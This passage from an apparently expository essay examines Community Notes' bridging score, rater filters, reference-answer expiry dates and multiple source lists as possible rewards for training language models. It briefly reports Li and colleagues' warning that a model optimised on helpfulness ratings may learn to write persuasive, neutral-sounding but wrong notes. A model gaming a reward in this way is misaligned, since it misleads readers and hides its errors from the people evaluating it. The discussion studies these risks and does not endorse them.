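The term μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and iᵤ is the user's own leniency. The terms fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the user and the note on a single scale of viewpoints, which the program infers from which users rated the same notes similarly. The crowds that rated news sites were instead balanced by people's stated party. The term iₙ is the note's helpfulness after the program has accounted for viewpoint. In the 2022 version, a note needed an iₙ of at least 0.40 to be published.

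The model fits these numbers to the ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty on iₙ is 0.15 × iₙ², which has five times the weight of the viewpoint penalty, 0.03 × fₙ². In the example below, the users' values are fixed, with a baseline μ + iᵤ of 0.5 and an fᵤ of +1 for users on one side and −1 for users on the other. With enough ratings for a close fit, the results are roughly as follows.

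| Ratings | iₙ | fₙ | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides say helpful | 0.50 | 0 | Yes |
| One side says helpful, the other not helpful | 0 | 0.50 | No |
| Only the +1 side rates it, and all say helpful | 0.08 | 0.42 | No |

In the last row, iₙ and fₙ must add up to 0.5, and the penalty is smallest when fₙ is five times iₙ. Support from one side therefore counts mostly as a sign of shared viewpoint, whereas a simple vote would have been unanimous in favor of publishing the note.

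In a survey in April 2022, people who saw notes that scored well under this model were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw only the post. In a live test, users who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost. The company's own staff ran both tests. The effect on readers is convincing because they randomised who saw the notes. But the tests measured whether notes changed people's minds, which a persuasive false note would also do.

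Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose using this score to train models that write notes. A reward model would predict how different kinds of users would rate a draft, calculate the resulting iₙ, and use it as the reward. The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no such training. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) does train a model with a method also called reinforcement learning from community feedback, but the feedback comes from citations, which measure popularity among researchers, not agreement between opposing camps.

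There is some evidence that raters penalise partisan sources. Solovev and Pröllochs (2025), in *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks*, analysed 21,307 notes that link to outlets rated by MBFC. An increase of one standard deviation in the bias of the linked sources lowered the odds of a helpful vote by about 2%, which is a very small effect. If 60% of voters would otherwise find a note helpful, the share would fall to about 59.5%. They estimate that even a link to a highly biased site such as Breitbart makes a helpful vote only about 7% less likely than a link to Reuters does.

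The finding also supports the proposal less directly than it seems to. Solovev and Pröllochs counted all helpful votes equally and didn't use iₙ, so their result doesn't measure agreement across viewpoints. It also relies on MBFC's bias ratings, which were available for only about half of the links.

Another result from the same paper illustrates the main objection, that wide acceptance doesn't make a claim true. Notes that linked to scientific literature had about 12% lower odds of a helpful vote, while those that linked to professional fact-checkers had 41% higher odds. Perhaps journal articles are hard to read on a phone, or note writers cite journals on more divisive subjects. Whatever the reason, a model trained on these votes could learn to cite Snopes instead of the study Snopes relied on.

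Li and colleagues warn that a model trained to maximise helpfulness ratings may learn to write persuasive, neutral-sounding notes that are wrong. They also warn that better models could assemble convincing evidence for nearly any claim. They expect a model trained this way to settle on bland, inoffensive prose, and suggest an extra reward for trying new approaches.

The scoring model may also bridge the wrong divide. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted it to 212.9 million public ratings with two scales of viewpoint instead of one. The second scale clearly improved predictions of unseen ratings, while a third added almost nothing. They interpret the first scale as left versus right and the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news. The second label is tentative because it rests mainly on which topics lie at the extremes (Ukraine and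 COVID-19), and their test of whether the scale carries over to new topics doesn't confirm it.

If the label is right, it matters for source rankings, because disputes over which sources to trust are largely about whether to trust institutions. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those closest to neutral on the second scale and 11.7% of those furthest from it. Andreou and Sirivianos caution that some of the rejected notes may just be less helpful, and find that they would still go unpublished under the current rule if a second scale were added. A reward based on this score would probably penalise an answer that relies on a health agency if enough raters distrust the agency, whether or not the agency is right.

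The filter on raters has a similar effect. In the 2022 version, users stayed in the final calculation only if at least 66% of their early ratings matched the notes' provisional verdicts. That removes careless and malicious raters, but also people who regularly disagree with the consensus and turn out to be right. Together with a similar filter on authors, it excluded about half of all raters.

### Expiry dates and omitted questions

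A dataset could store each reference answer's source, the date someone checked it, and an expiry date, after which the grader must skip the question until someone renews the answer. Models seem able to use such dates, since in the tests by Ahmed and colleagues they almost always applied an expiry date stated in the text.

Choosing the date is harder. If an answer changes at a steady rate, once every T days on average, and a developer accepts a probability ε that the reference is out of date, the reference can last for

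t = −T × ln(1 − ε).

If the tolerated chance that an answer has changed is 5%, an answer that changes once every four years needs checking after 75 days, and one that changes monthly needs checking after a day and a half. Few developers would pay people to check that often, and an automatic check would again depend on the choice of sources. A schedule based on averages also misses sudden reversals, such as the court order that restored the hepatitis B dose at birth. Expiring a reference whenever its source page changes would have missed the order too, unless the CDC had edited the page.

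Dates on documents help less when nobody states that the old answer is out of date. Cattan and colleagues gave models the publication date of each search result when available. Even when they also told Gemini that the conflict came from outdated or false information, it responded appropriately in only 80.3% of cases, and this was the smallest improvement in their table. A common mistake was to hedge between the old and new figures.

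For contested questions, a developer could leave the whole question out of training or leave only the disputed claims out of the score, as Scales and colleagues did with debatable answers. In the screening example, leaving out the disputed claims gives 8/8 to P, Q and the short answer that mentions neither the starting age nor the interval. This is better than marking conflicting claims as false, which gave the short answer the highest score.

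Leaving out the disputed question stops the reward from correcting any leaning the model picked up from its training text or earlier feedback. If a model takes the American side in 80% of its answers before training, it will probably do so in about 80% afterwards. Training on other questions could still shift the leaning, since the reward models studied by Fulay and colleagues leaned left after training on data with no obvious political content. A developer who wants a balanced model would have to measure its answers on the omitted questions and, if they lean, train on something that changes them.

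Chen, Asai and colleagues filtered for checkable facts, which probably already removes many questions of opinion. They didn't train the same model with those questions included, so the effect of leaving them out is unknown.

Omitting contested claims also gives power to whoever decides what is contested. If a health department's edit to a web page is enough to make "vaccines do not cause autism" count as contested, a model loses its reward for a well-supported answer. Requiring new evidence rather than just a new official statement would guard against this, but someone would then have to judge the evidence.

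### Scores under several source lists

A developer can score the same answers under several source lists and report how much the result changes. Suppose list A contains the American screening guidelines, list B the English ones, and list C both, with conflicting claims counted as unsupported. Answers P and Q come from the screening example, where P follows the American advice and Q the English. Answer R makes the eight undisputed claims in P and Q, then attributes a starting age and interval to each authority, for 12 claims in all. Answer S is like P but gets two of the undisputed facts wrong.

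| Answer | List A | List B | List C | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (American advice) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Q (English advice) | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| R (attributes both) | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.17 |
| S (American advice, two errors) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.20 |

R loses points under A and B because each of those lists lacks the other country's guidelines.

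The differences between answers are more informative than the range for a single answer, which is the same for P, Q and S. P scores 0.20 higher than S under every list, so that result doesn't depend on the choice of authority. The order of P and Q changes with the list, so ranking P above Q reflects which list was chosen.

Ge and colleagues came closest to such a test when they removed low-rated sources under two versions of the ratings. The table gives the percentage of the 611 claims on which each model's answer matched the fact-checkers' verdict.

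| Model | No filter | MBFC ratings | MBFC plus model-written ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 71.4 | 71.5 | 67.1 |
| Qwen-2 | 78.4 | 78.4 | 78.1 |
| Mistral | 77.6 | 77.7 | 75.5 |

Extending the ratings to more outlets lowered LLaMA-3.1's score by 4.4 points and Qwen-2's by only 0.3, so sensitivity to the list varies a lot between models. The models wrote new answers from each filtered set of pages, so this isn't the same as grading the same answers against both lists. The two lists also share all of MBFC's ratings, so lists from independent organisations might produce larger differences. Amatya and colleagues' comparison of Wikipedia and the web is closer in design, and there the choice of corpus decided whether a trained model scored higher than the untrained one on biographies.

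In training, a developer could use the mean score as the reward, which would make P and Q equal and put R slightly ahead. Using each answer's lowest score would also favour R. A stricter option is to learn only from pairs of answers that come out in the same order under every list, which would keep P over S and discard P against Q. This amounts to leaving out contested questions, but the developer identifies them by comparing results across lists instead of relying on annotators. Both approaches have the weakness of leaving the model's earlier leaning in place, and each additional list requires another round of searching and judging.

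The result still depends on who picks the lists. If a developer adds a fourth list that copies A, the mean for P rises to 0.90 and the mean for Q falls to 0.85. This is the copying problem from truth discovery again, now with whole lists. Using the lowest score instead of the mean avoids it, because a copy can't change the minimum, but then any one list can lower a score on its own. A single list of anti-vaccine sites would be enough to lower the score of every accurate answer about vaccines.
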